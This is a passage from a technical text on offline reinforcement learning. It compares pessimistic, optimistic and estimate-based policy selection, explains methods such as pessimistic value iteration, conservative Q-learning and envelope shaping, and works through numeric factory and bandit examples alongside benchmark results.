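When there is no baseline to protect, an analyst who has used the log to bound every policy's value can choose the policy with the highest lower bound (pessimism) or the highest upper bound (optimism), or can ignore the bounds and choose the policy with the highest estimated value. Most offline methods are pessimistic.

### What each choice costs

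Suppose that low(π) ≤ J(π) ≤ up(π) holds for all policies at once, and let π* be the best policy. If π_low is the policy with the highest lower bound, then

J(π*) − J(π_low) ≤ J(π*) − low(π_low) ≤ J(π*) − low(π*)

The first inequality holds because π_low's true value is at least its lower bound, and the second because no policy has a higher lower bound than π_low. Pessimism therefore loses at most the gap between the best policy's true value and its lower bound.

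If π_up is the policy with the highest upper bound, then J(π*) ≤ up(π*) ≤ up(π_up), and so

J(π*) − J(π_up) ≤ up(π_up) − J(π_up)

Optimistic learning selects π_up, the policy with the highest upper bound, and loses at most the distance between that bound and the policy's true value. The corresponding limit for pessimistic learning involves π*, which does not depend on the log, whereas π_up does. A policy with few relevant records has a high upper bound for that reason alone, so optimistic learning tends to select policies for which the limit on its loss is large.

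If each policy's estimated value is within b(π) of its true value, choosing the policy with the highest estimate, π_est, loses at most b(π*) + b(π_est) relative to the best policy, π*. The first term bounds how much π* is underestimated, and the second bounds how much π_est is overestimated.

In the earlier example with 400 records of action A and 4 of action B, the joint 95% confidence intervals run from 0.526 to 0.674 for A and from 0.16 to 1 for B.

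| Rule | Choice | Largest possible loss within the intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Highest lower bound | A | 0.47 (A pays 0.526, B pays 1) |
| Highest estimate | B | 0.51 (A pays 0.674, B pays 0.16) |
| Highest upper bound | B | 0.51 (the same case) |

The three rules have almost equally bad worst cases. Pessimism loses nothing if A is better, and the other two rules lose nothing if B is better. With only two options, there is little reason to prefer one rule over another based on this log.

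Pessimism helps when many options are poorly sampled. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, describe a choice among 1,000 actions. The first succeeds 99% of the time and has 10,000 records. The others succeed 1% of the time and have one record each. At least one of those single records is almost certainly a success, which gives its action a perfect average, so a bad action almost always has the highest estimate. Upper bounds do not help, because they all equal 1 after clipping. The lower bound is about 0.97 for the first action and 0 for the others, so pessimism chooses correctly.

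Buckman and colleagues argue that long decision problems resemble this example, with whole policies in place of actions. With 30 states and two actions in each, there are about a billion deterministic policies, and data collected by a few similar policies contain little information about most of them. They prove that methods that treat the estimated model as correct are guaranteed to do well only if the data determine the value of every policy, a condition that pessimistic methods do not need.

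### Pessimistic value iteration

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) applies the lower-bound rule to processes with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Its algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, is the lower half of Reboul and Halconruy's upper-lower value iteration, with clipping after every step and a general penalty Γ(s,a) in place of the bonus. It returns the policy that takes the action with the highest lower value in each state. The guarantee mainly requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the penalty is at least as large as the error in the estimated Bellman update at every state, action and step.

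The proof uses the shortfall ι(s,a), which is the true Bellman update of the estimated next values minus the estimate that the algorithm assigns to the pair. Jin and colleagues show that the loss against the best policy equals the sum of three terms:

- the total of ι along the best policy's path
- minus the total of ι along the learned policy's path
- the estimated advantage of the best policy's actions over the learned policy's actions, along the best policy's path

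The last term cannot be positive, because the learned policy always takes the action with the highest estimate. A valid penalty keeps ι between 0 and 2Γ, so the middle term cannot be positive either. What remains is

loss ≤ 2 × (expected total penalty along the best policy's path)

Without the penalty, ι can be negative, and the middle term then adds to the loss. The learned policy favors pairs whose estimates are too high, as Q-learning did with the factory's lucky record. Jin and colleagues call this effect spurious correlation, because the policy and the errors come from the same data.

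If the process has 10 steps and the penalty is 0.05 at every pair the best policy visits, the loss is at most 1.0, no matter how little data the log contains about other pairs. This bound equals the gap between that policy's envelopes under the earlier rule, which is twice the total bonus. The learner cannot compute the bound from the log because the best policy and the environment's true probabilities are unknown.

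Many penalties satisfy the condition, and they differ greatly in size. For a problem with S states, A actions and H steps, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) lists a basic version with the penalty C × H × ln(HSA/δ)/√n, where n is the number of records of the state-action pair and C is a constant. With 30 states, 3 actions, 10 steps, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, the penalty is 98/√n. It exceeds the largest possible total reward until a pair has about 100 records, and is still 0.98 at 10,000 records. In the same problem, Reboul and Halconruy's variance-based bonus was 0.10 at 10,000 records, at a step where next values had a standard deviation of 1.

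For large state spaces, Jin and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. The penalty is then β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where φ is the state-action pair's feature vector and Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of the outer products of the logged feature vectors. If every pair has its own feature, this equals β/√(n+1), so the formula extends counting to pairs that share features. When K runs cover the best policy's features well, the loss is on the order of d^(3/2)H²/√K. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with d = 10 and H = 10, it takes about 100,000 runs for this to fall below 10, the largest possible total reward.

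Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can have a better worst-case guarantee in these linear problems, up to factors that depend on d and H. The uncertainty along the best policy's path comes from the log, so no algorithm can remove it.

### Pessimism at the starting state only

A penalty at every state-action pair combines worst cases that might not be possible together. In the earlier example with two working machines and one worn one, every candidate that passed the test gave the repair policy an average value of 18⅓ per machine, but separate lower bounds for each state gave it 11⅔. A rule based on the separate bounds would choose a policy known to earn exactly 15 per machine over the repair policy, even though the repair policy is better under every candidate that passed.

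Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by taking the worst case only once, at the starting state. For each policy π, they keep the set of candidate Q-functions that nearly satisfy the Bellman equation on the log, and they choose

the policy π with the highest value of: minimum over surviving candidates f of f(s₀,π)

These methods decide whether to keep a candidate Q-function by measuring its average squared Bellman error and subtracting the smallest error that any function in the class achieves when predicting the same targets. The subtraction removes the error caused by the environment's randomness, which even the true Q-function has. For running a worn machine, the true Q-function and the best predictor of the targets both have an average squared error of 12, so the difference is zero. The subtraction works only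 if the class contains, at least approximately, the Bellman update of each candidate, which is the completeness condition from earlier.

Although the algorithm uses only the lower end of the interval, the proof uses both. Let Δ(π) be the highest minus the lowest starting value among the candidates that survive for π. If Q^π always survives, then for any policy π and the chosen policy π̂,

J(π̂) ≥ lowest value for π̂ ≥ lowest value for π = highest value for π − Δ(π) ≥ J(π) − Δ(π)

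The chosen policy is therefore worse than π by at most Δ(π), the width of the interval that an evaluator would report for π. If a good policy has a narrow interval, pessimism chooses a policy that is at most slightly worse.

Xie and colleagues prove that the loss against the best policy shrinks at the rate √(C/n), where C compares the candidates' Bellman errors on the pairs the policy visits with their errors on the log. C is never larger than C_π, the ratio of visit frequencies, and can be much smaller if the candidates behave similarly on both sets of pairs. In linear problems with few actions, their method needs fewer samples than the penalty method of Jin and colleagues by a factor on the order of d.

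If the class is exactly right, the cutoff on squared Bellman error for surviving candidates is 139 × V_max² × ln(|F||Π|/δ)/n, where V_max is the largest possible value and |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidates and policies. For the factory log's 12,000 records, with a million candidates, a million policies, δ = 0.05 and rewards rescaled so that V_max = 5, the cutoff is about 8.9, and the largest possible squared error is 25. Candidates with typical errors of about 3 would therefore survive. With 1.2 million records, candidates with typical errors of about 0.3 would still survive.

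Searching over all policies and candidates is also impractical for large classes. Xie and colleagues give a version that replaces the cutoff with a penalty on the Bellman error. This version is computationally efficient but has a somewhat weaker guarantee. The critic in ATAC, the algorithm that compares a policy with the behavior policy, uses a similar penalty.

### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020, gets low values from the training loss instead of computing a bound. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the loss as

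½ × average of [Q(s,a) − Bellman update of Q]² + α × (average of Q(s,π) − average of Q(s,a))

All averages are over the log, and Q(s,π) is the average of Q over the actions π would take. α controls the degree of conservatism. Minimizing the α term lowers the values of the policy's actions and raises those of the recorded actions. ATAC's critic uses almost the same two terms, but conservative Q-learning computes each Bellman target from the previous Q-function and holds it fixed while fitting the next one.

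In a problem with few states, we can set the derivative to zero and solve for the minimum:

Q(s,a) = Bellman update − α × (π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1)

π_b(a|s) is the share of records in state s that took action a. The loss lowers the value of actions that π takes more often than they appear in the log, and raises the value of those it takes less often. Suppose the log contains two actions equally often and π takes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The update lowers the first value by 0.8α and raises the second by the same amount. Weighted by π's probabilities, the average change is −0.64α. This average is never positive, whatever the probabilities.

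The result is a lower bound on the policy's value in each state, which is an average over its actions, but not on the value of every action. Kim and Oh adapt a theorem by Kumar and colleagues that bounds this average when α is large enough. If we drop the last term of the loss, the penalty becomes α × π(a|s)/π_b(a|s), which is never negative. Apart from sampling error, the estimate is then a lower bound for every action. But this penalty lowers the estimated value of even a policy identical to the behavior policy by α at every step, or 5α in total with a discount factor of 0.8.

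The factory log with the lucky record shows how the estimate depends on α. The repair policy chooses almost the same actions as those in the log, so its estimated value stays at 20. The never-repair policy always runs worn machines, which happened in only one of the log's 4,000 records of worn machines, so it incurs a penalty of 3,999α each time it runs one.

| α | Estimated value of never repairing (true value 10) |
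|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 0.001 | 16.7 |
| 0.0015 | 10.0 |
| 0.002 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | −103 |

With α = 0.001, the estimate is not a lower bound. With α = 0.01, it is far below −10, the lowest value any policy could have. An α of 0.0015 works, but we can choose it only because we know that the lucky reward is 6 above the true average. The theorem requires α to outweigh the sampling error, which the loss does not measure. An evaluator who sees an estimate of 16.7 or 3.3 therefore cannot tell whether it is above or below the true value, or by how much. In an envelope, the bonus is calculated from the number of records, so we know what the distance from the estimate to the bound means.

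Until recently, the theory of conservative Q-learning covered only problems with a table of values. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, give the first guarantee for general classes of functions. They assume that the class contains Q*, that a second class contains the Bellman updates, and that the logged visits match the environment's flow from each step to the next. They also add a cost, with weight τ, for moving away from a reference policy. The loss is then at most on the order of

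H⁴/τ² × (λH² ln(|F||G|/δ)/n + HC/λ)

where λ is the weight on the Bellman error, C measures how well the log covers the best policy, and |F| and |G| are the sizes of the two classes. A small λ makes the second term large, and a large λ increases the first. With the best λ, the bound shrinks like 1/√n, but slowly. For H = 10, τ = 1, C = 2, a million functions in each class and δ = 0.05, it falls below the largest possible reward of 10 only at about 240 billion records, before constants. The result explains why the method can work, but is not useful for setting λ or bounding the loss on a real dataset.

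### When the bound is on Q* instead of the policy

The proof of Liu and colleagues shows that the estimated starting value in conservative Q-learning is at most the optimal value, plus an error term. This does not make it a lower bound on the value of the policy that the method returns. Liu and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when a method is pessimistic about Q*. Suppose there are two actions, x and y, and two candidates for Q*:

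| Candidate | Value of x | Value of y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

One pessimistic method selects the candidate with the lowest optimal value, which is candidate 2, and takes its best action, y. This loses 1 if candidate 1 is the true one. Choosing the action with the highest worst-case value instead gives x, which loses at most 0.02.

A narrow bracket on Q* can also fail to show which action to take. In another construction by Liu and colleagues, the first action is u or v. One of them has a mean reward Δ higher than the other and leads to a safe state, where the recorded action z gives a reward of 1. The other leads to a risky state, where z gives 0 and two unrecorded actions give 1 and −2. An optimal player knows which unrecorded action gives 1, so Q* is 1.5 for the action that leads to the risky state and 1.5 + Δ for the other. The log determines Q* at the start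 to within Δ. But a learner who cannot risk the unrecorded actions loses 1 + Δ by choosing wrongly between u and v.

The log consists of separate transitions, with many intermediate states between the first action and the last. The learner can therefore connect u or v to the safe state only by detecting the small reward difference or by seeing the same intermediate state in two kinds of record. With Δ = 0.01 and 10¹² states, this takes on the order of 10,000 samples, even though there are only four candidate functions, the class is complete and the log covers the best policy. The required number of samples grows without limit as Δ shrinks and the number of states rises.

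Bounds on the value of a particular policy would show the difficulty. The policy that takes u and then z is worth 0.5 in some environments consistent with the log and 1.5 + Δ in others, so a valid interval for its value must be wide until there is enough data to tell these environments apart.

### Using longer stretches of the recorded runs

Conservative Q-learning can also be too pessimistic, since a large α pushes the values of useful but rare actions far below their true values. Kim and Oh reduce this problem by replacing the usual Bellman update, which uses one recorded reward and then the current estimate, with the update from Peng's Q(λ), an older online method. Peng's Q(λ) averages updates that follow the recorded run for one step, two steps and so on, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ for each extra step.

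For a fixed log, repeated updates converge to the Q-function of a mixed policy that follows the behavior policy with probability λ and the learned policy otherwise. A small α is enough because the log contains much more evidence about this mixture than about the learned policy alone. Kim and Oh prove that, for large enough α, the estimate is again a lower bound on average over the mixture's actions, and that the mixture is at least as good as the behavior policy. Their bound on the loss against the best policy has one term that grows with λ if the behavior policy is poor, and another that grows with α and shrinks as λ rises. A high λ therefore suits data from a good behavior policy.

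They tested the method on the D4RL robot datasets, with five training runs per dataset. The average scores per dataset are:

| Tasks | Datasets | Conservative Q-learning | With Peng's Q(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots | 15 | 67.3 | 83.5 |
| Robot hand | 8 | 11.7 | 20.8 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 6 | 50.6 | 66.3 |

The score rose from 53.0 to 99.7 on one hopping-robot dataset but fell from 84.0 to 68.6 on one maze dataset. On three walking-robot tasks, the new method's scores also varied less with α. Kim and Oh note that it can do worse on low-quality data, where following the recorded runs is a disadvantage. Like the original, when used for evaluation it produces only a single estimate, for a mixed policy, with no measure of how far that estimate is from the true value.

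### What an evaluator gets from each method

| Method | Output | Main condition for the guarantee | Computation | Use for evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower envelopes | Two bounds | Valid bonuses, or a correct assumption about smoothness or the value class | Two value iterations, or two searches | An interval |
| Pessimistic value iteration | Policy and lower envelope | Penalty at least as large as the estimation error everywhere | One value iteration | Lower bound |
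| Bellman-consistent pessimism | Policy and lower bound on its value | Nearly correct and complete value class | Search over all policies and candidates | Lower bound; a second search for the maximum gives an interval |
| Conservative Q-learning | Policy and one Q-function | Large enough α | Ordinary deep Q-learning with one more term | An estimate, probably low, at an unknown distance |

Learning a policy doesn't require the upper bound, and computing only the lower one usually takes less computation. When evaluating a policy, however, a low lower bound can mean either that the policy is poor or that there is too little data to tell. In the factory, the never-repair policy has a lower bound of 3⅓, so a pessimistic learner would rank it equal to a policy known to earn exactly 3⅓. Their upper bounds are 30 and 3⅓, so more data might reveal that the never-repair policy is excellent but cannot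 improve the estimate for the other.

A lower bound is enough for checking a policy against a fixed floor, as Thomas and colleagues do.

### The case against pessimism

In one-step problems, pessimism has no real advantage when rules are judged by their worst loss over all environments. Let b be the largest margin of error for any action. By the derivations above, the loss is at most 2b whether a rule uses the lower bounds, the estimates or the upper bounds.

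No other rule can have a much smaller worst-case loss than these three. Suppose action A is known to have an average reward of 0.5, and action B has four records, each a success or a failure, and an average reward of either 0.375 or 0.625. In at least one of these two cases, any rule will choose wrongly at least 31% of the time. With 400 records of B, the same problem arises when its average differs from 0.5 by a tenth as much. The worst-case loss of the best possible rule therefore shrinks like one over the square root of the smallest number of records, and the three simple rules match this rate up to a constant and a logarithm.

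Pessimism fails when the example of Buckman and colleagues is reversed. Suppose the action with 10,000 records succeeds 5% of the time, and the other 999 actions have one record each and succeed 99% of the time. The 5% action has the highest lower bound, so pessimism picks it and loses 0.94 in success probability. Choosing the action with the highest average almost certainly finds a 99% action.

Defenders of pessimism can reply that the two examples are not equally likely in practice. Logs often come from people or programs that were trying to do well, so the actions they took most often are likely to be good. The worst-case measure does not account for this, because it scores every rule on the environment where the best action has the fewest records. Pessimism does well on a measure that requires a small loss whenever the log covers the best policy, and the result of Jin and colleagues is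 a guarantee of this kind.

A separate objection to pessimism applies when the program can keep learning after deployment. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, consider two slot-machine arms. The log contains only plays of the first arm, which pays 0.5 on average, and the program then plays 100 rounds. A strongly pessimistic program plays the first arm every time and earns 0.5 per round. Their program maximizes the average result over the environments that are plausible given the log, so it tries the unknown arm for a few rounds and then keeps whichever arm seems better.

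Suppose the program needs ten tries to find out which arm is better. If the unknown arm always gives a reward of 0, those tries reduce the program's average reward to 0.45 per round. If the arm always gives 1, the program averages 1. Exploration risks little here because a bad try loses at most one round's reward, unlike a bad try of an untested drug.

The NEUBAY algorithm applies this idea to simulated robots. It trains 100 models of the environment on the log and treats each as a plausible world. It then uses these simulated worlds to train a policy with a memory of the whole run. The algorithm ends a simulated run when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the log, instead of penalizing uncertain actions.

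The simulated runs are long, often hundreds of steps, because short ones lead to severe overestimates. With a discount factor of 0.99, the program's own estimate of the value beyond the end of the run has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.13 after 200. The rest of the total comes from simulated rewards, which tend to have less bias.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method compared |
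|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, walking and running robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL, similar robots with narrower data | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL, robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (best method that uses a model) |
| D4RL, maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (best method that uses a model) |

NEUBAY has the best average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and the difference is statistically significant on 3. It is among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 datasets of medium quality with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. These results show that a method can be competitive without a pessimistic penalty, but not that pessimism is generally worse.

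Ni and colleagues also added a penalty for uncertainty to NEUBAY and kept everything else the same. This is a cleaner test of pessimism than comparing different algorithms:

| Benchmark | No penalty | Weight 0.2 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, walking and running robots | 80.1 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL | 64.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (3 datasets) | 42.2 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
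| Maze (4 datasets) | 43.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Little or no penalty works better on average, but the effect varies between datasets. On one hopping-robot dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety matters and advise against the method for narrow data.

Their comparison also has a weakness common to most of the field. They tuned two settings for each dataset by running the resulting policies in the true environment, as the developers of the competing methods had done. An organization with only logged data cannot do this, and the best penalty weight differed between datasets.

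## What the upper envelope adds

A learner that will never collect more data can choose its policy from lower bounds alone. Upper bounds matter when someone must decide which options to drop permanently and which to try next.

### Discarding actions

If the envelopes enclose Q* and the upper bound of action x is below the lower bound of action y in the same state, x cannot be optimal and needs no further testing. Fonteneau and colleagues applied this rule to whole action sequences, and Engelen and colleagues used it with bounds that needed no data.

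The factory knows from its log that repairing a worn machine is worth 15. It has only one record of running a worn machine, so the upper bound on the value of running one is 30, and running could still be better than repairing. Suppose the factory collects 16 such records, 4 with a reward of 6 and 12 with −2, and already knows that a worn machine stays worn when it runs. The average reward is 0, and the Hoeffding margin at δ = 0.05 is 2.72 for rewards that span 8 units. Running a worn machine forever is then worth at most 2.72 × 5 = 13.6, and running it once before repairing it is worth at most 2.72 + 12 = 14.7. Both are below 15. A pessimistic learner would repair the machine with either 1 record or 16, but the factory needs the upper bound to know that it can stop testing.

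An invalid envelope is especially harmful here. If the upper bound on the best action is too low, the learner drops that action and never collects the records that would expose the mistake. An upper bound that is too high only leads to some unnecessary tests.

### Choosing what to try next

Jiang and Huang connect their minimax interval to R-max, an exploration rule that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2003. R-max plans as if every unfamiliar state gave the highest possible reward forever. The resulting policy either does well in the real environment or collects data in unfamiliar states. R-min, the cautious counterpart, assumes the lowest possible reward instead.

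Jiang and Huang consider a log with unlimited records of every action in some states, including the starting state, and no records in the others. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max. The value class contains every function between 0 and R_max/(1−γ), and the weight class contains all non-negative weights up to a large limit. They prove that any policy's upper bound then equals its value in the R-max environment, and its lower bound equals its value in the R-min environment. Choosing the policy with the highest upper bound is therefore the R-max rule, and choosing the one with the highest lower bound is the R-min rule.

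Because the value class contains every possible Q-function, the lower bound is valid in every environment that fits the log. The R-min environment fits the log, so the lower bound cannot exceed the policy's value there.

The other half uses the definition of L(w,q) as the starting value q(s₀,π) plus the weighted average of r + γq(s′,π) − q(s,a). An unseen state appears in the log only as s′, never as s, so its value enters the formula only with a plus sign, and the minimum over q sets it to 0. If w matches the policy's visits to known states in the R-min environment, all other values of q cancel, leaving the reward that the policy collects in known states. This reward is the policy's value in the R-min environment, so the lower bound is at least this large. For the upper bound, the maximum sets the unseen values to R_max/(1−γ) instead.

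The same reasoning applies to the factory if we treat running a worn machine as unseen. The never-repair policy has an upper bound of 30 and a lower bound of 3⅓, and the repair policy is worth exactly 20. The R-min rule repairs, while the R-max rule runs worn machines until the records lower the never-repair policy's upper bound. Each trial loses 15 − 12 = 3 compared with an immediate repair, so 16 trials lose at most 48. If running a worn machine always earned 6, the same trials would reveal a policy worth 30 instead of 20.

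For larger problems, Jiang and Huang prove an "optimal-or-explore" guarantee. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest upper bound, and suppose it falls short of the best policy by some loss. Then its visits differ from every reweighting of the log that the weight class allows by at least

(1−γ) × loss / (2R_max)

If the weight class can represent everything the log covers, π̂ must therefore visit something the log doesn't cover. This guarantee is weak in the factory example. With rewards shifted to the range from 0 to 8, the never-repair policy's loss of 10 implies a difference of at least 0.125 out of 5 discounted visits, while the policy spends 3⅓ of those visits running worn machines.

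Exploration also requires weaker assumptions about the value class than cautious learning does. The guarantee for the policy with the highest lower bound requires the class to represent the Q-function of every policy under consideration. For the policy with the highest upper bound, Jiang and Huang compare π̂ only with policies whose Q-functions the class can represent, and assume nothing about the rest. Overestimating a bad policy matters less in exploration, because trying the policy corrects the error.

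The experiments are preliminary, because searching over policies, weights and value functions together is difficult. They use a simplified version that suits nearly deterministic environments. With data from a policy that rarely explored, maximizing the lower bound reliably gave good policies. As expected, maximizing the upper bound did not give high rewards, and it led to exploration only in some cases.

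### How long the policy will run

Trials are useful only if enough time remains to use what the learner finds out. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) study this in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, for a learner that receives a log and then repeats a one-step decision many times.

For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a log shows an average reward of 0.6 for option A but has no record of option B. If B's average reward is 0.3, a learner that always takes the option with the highest upper bound tries B 21 times before B's upper bound falls below 0.6 (with δ = 0.05 and observed averages that match the true ones). A learner that always takes the option with the highest lower bound never tries B, even if B's average reward is 0.9.

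| Rounds | Total loss of the upper-bound rule if B pays 0.3 | Total loss of the lower-bound rule if B pays 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 21 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 300 |

Up to round 21, the two rules have the same worst loss. The argument for caution in a short deployment is instead that the lower-bound rule never does worse than the policy that produced the log, which always chose A. The upper-bound rule can fall 6.3 behind that policy before it improves.

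Sentenac and colleagues therefore measure losses against both the best option and the logging policy. Their algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound for every option and moves from the cautious rule towards the optimistic one as rounds accumulate. They prove that it does nearly as well as the better of the two rules at any point. For each option, it uses the highest lower bound computed so far, so an unlucky run of results cannot reduce that bound. The proof covers only one-step decisions, but they expect the idea to extend further.

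### Envelope shaping

Reboul and Halconruy use offline envelopes to speed up later learning in problems with many steps. Their method, envelope shaping, modifies an online algorithm called UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration). Before each run, UCBVI repeats the upper half of upper-lower value iteration with its current counts, then takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. Envelope shaping changes the estimates and the bonuses.

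Clipping lowers any estimate above the offline upper envelope to the envelope's value. Suppose the best action in a state is worth 6 and the offline upper bound for another action is 5. The estimate for the other action never exceeds 5, and with valid bonuses the estimate for the best action stays at 6 or above. The learner therefore never takes the worse action, even though the algorithm never compares an upper bound with a lower one. An explicit elimination rule that uses both envelopes is one proposal for future work.

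**Bonuses.** After N visits to a state-action pair, the bonus is

b = 2σ√(L/N) + (14/3) × R × L/N

where L is a logarithm. R is the highest upper value minus the lowest lower value among the states of the next step. To get σ, write D for the gap between the envelopes at a state and M for their midpoint:

σ = (standard deviation of M over the next states) + ½ × √(average of D² over the next states)

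The bonus has to cover the error in the estimated average of V* at the next state, and this error depends on how much V* varies. V* is unknown, but it is never further than D/2 from M, so its standard deviation is at most σ.

Suppose that a pair leads to one of two equally likely states, that these are the only states at the next step, and that at most 5 units of reward remain. After 1,000 visits, with L = 25.7 (30 states, 3 actions, 10 steps, a million runs and δ = 0.05), the bonuses are:

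| Offline envelopes for the two next states | σ | R | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 for both (no information) | 2.5 | 5 | 1.40 |
| 1 to 3, and 2 to 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.84 |
| 1.9 to 2.1, and 2.9 to 3.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.34 |
| exactly 2, and exactly 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.28 |

The last row is the limit, because no offline data can remove the difference between the two states' true values.

An earlier method by Gupta and colleagues required the user to supply a function Ṽ and a factor β such that V* always lies between Ṽ and βṼ. The same β applies to every state, so if the bounds at one state are 1 and 8, β must be at least 8 everywhere. With separate upper and lower envelopes, uncertainty about one state doesn't widen the bounds at all the others.

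### What determines the regret

Regret is the total reward that a learner loses, over all its online runs, compared with the best policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Reboul and Halconruy's bound on the regret after T runs of H steps is

R_max × (√(THP) + P + √T) + D_max × (√(THP) + SHP + SH√T)

Here R_max is the largest R at any step, whereas Jiang and Huang use the same symbol for the highest reward. D_max is the largest gap at any state, and S is the number of states. P is the number of state-action pairs whose offline upper bound is at least the optimal value of their state, and clipping keeps the learner away from all other pairs.

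More offline data can shrink D_max towards zero, but R_max cannot fall below the spread of the optimal values within a step. D_max also has a much larger multiplier. With 30 states, 10 steps and none of the 90 pairs ruled out, the terms that grow with √T are about 30 × R_max and 330 × D_max. The D_max term is therefore larger until D_max falls below about a tenth of R_max.

The evidence that a realistic dataset helps is experimental, because the earlier formula linking the gap to the number of offline runs is too loose to show it. In an environment with 10 steps, 30 states and 3 actions, regret averaged over 10 random seeds fell as the number of offline runs grew and was well below that of ordinary UCBVI. In a second set of experiments, Reboul and Halconruy tested what the lower envelope contributes. Rewards came only at the last step and lay in a chosen range, so all optimal values lay in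 that range too. They turned clipping off, used 6,000 offline runs and a million online runs, and compared bonuses that used both envelopes with bonuses that used only the upper one.

If all values lie between 0.9 and 1, a learner with only the upper envelope has to treat them as anywhere from 0 to 1. With tight envelopes on both sides, R is 0.1 instead of 1, and the bonuses are about a tenth as large. In the experiments, using both envelopes helped most when the values were far from zero. When they were close to zero, the lower envelope added almost no information. The upper envelope thus indicates where exploration might be useful, and the lower one helps determine how much the learner needs.

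Reboul and Halconruy also ran a version of UCBVI that added the offline records to its initial counts, and it had lower regret than either method for the same number of offline runs. This makes sense because the counts retain information about every transition, while the envelopes reduce it to a few numbers per state.

Passing on only the envelopes keeps confidential records out of the online stage but does not formally guarantee privacy. The gap between the envelopes at a state-action pair depends on how many records that pair has, so someone who receives a hospital's envelopes could estimate how often the hospital used a rare treatment. If the records can be shared, it is better to add them to the counts.

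### One value function for every confidence level

Envelopes depend on a failure rate δ that the analyst fixes in advance. *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kumar and Levine, 2022) instead makes δ an input to the Q-function. It defines Q(s,a,δ) as the largest lower bound on Q*(s,a) that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The value becomes less cautious as δ increases.

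The choice of action can depend on δ. In the earlier example, action A had 400 records with an average of 0.6, and action B had 4 records with an average of 0.9. At δ = 0.05, the one-sided Hoeffding lower bounds are 0.54 for A and 0.29 for B. At δ = 0.5, they are 0.57 and 0.61. The action with the higher lower bound changes from A to B when δ rises above about 0.41.

With a table of values, the update is

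Q(s,a,δ) ← maximum over δ₁, δ₂ ≤ δ of: Bellman update of Q(·,·,δ₂) − α√(ln(1/δ₁)/n)

where n is the number of records of the pair. The maximum ensures that the value never falls as δ rises. Hong and colleagues prove that, for some α, Q(s,a,δ) is a lower bound on Q* with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem does not specify that α, and with a wrong one the label δ no longer matches the true failure rate. With neural networks, they replace the explicit bonus with a penalty like that of conservative Q-learning, and the bound then holds for the value of each state instead of each action.

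After deployment, the policy can change its δ. It keeps a set of δ levels and favors those whose Q-functions better satisfy the Bellman equation on the observations so far. In one test, a program learned to cross a grid with lava, where 30% of its moves went in an unintended direction. At deployment the rate dropped to 15%, so shorter, riskier routes became worthwhile. Conservative Q-learning with a strong penalty kept to the long route, while the adaptive policy became less cautious within ten runs.

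Hong and colleagues then compared the methods on 17 Atari video games, with scores scaled so that random play gets 0 and an early deep Q-learning program gets 100. The datasets came from the records of another learning program:

| Data | Conservative Q-learning | REM (mixtures of Q-functions) | Their method, δ fixed | Their method, δ adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% sample | 56.9 | 16.5 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
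| 5% sample | 105.7 | 60.2 | 105.9 | 110.1 |
| First 10% of training | 65.8 | 73.8 | 64.7 | 77.8 |

The confidence intervals of the adaptive version and the best competitor overlap on all three datasets. The adaptive version clearly beats conservative Q-learning only on the last dataset, where the data came from a poor early policy.

Hong and colleagues also train upper bounds, for use when the program can collect more data. The policy then takes the action with the highest upper bound among those whose lower bound is at least β times the best lower bound in that state. In the example with δ = 0.05, B has the higher upper bound. With β = 0.5, the threshold is 0.27 and the policy tries B, but with β = 0.6, the threshold is 0.32 and the policy stays with A. The rule assumes values are positive. If the best lower bound were −10, β = 0.5 would set the threshold at −5 and exclude every action.

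Each method first trained on the 1% dataset for five Atari games and then played them. This extension had the best final score in four of the games. In Asterix, its score rose from 25.9 to 159.5, while conservative Q-learning's rose from 18.6 to 52.7. Neither competing method adapts its caution or uses upper bounds, so the comparison does not separate the effects of these two features.

### When the starting estimate is too low

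Low estimates can hurt a policy as soon as it starts learning online. Suppose a policy's usual action is worth 10, but conservative training estimates it at 2. The program tries another action worth 5 and observes about 5. The policy then switches to the new action because it looks better. The policy recovers only after the program has corrected its estimate of the original action.

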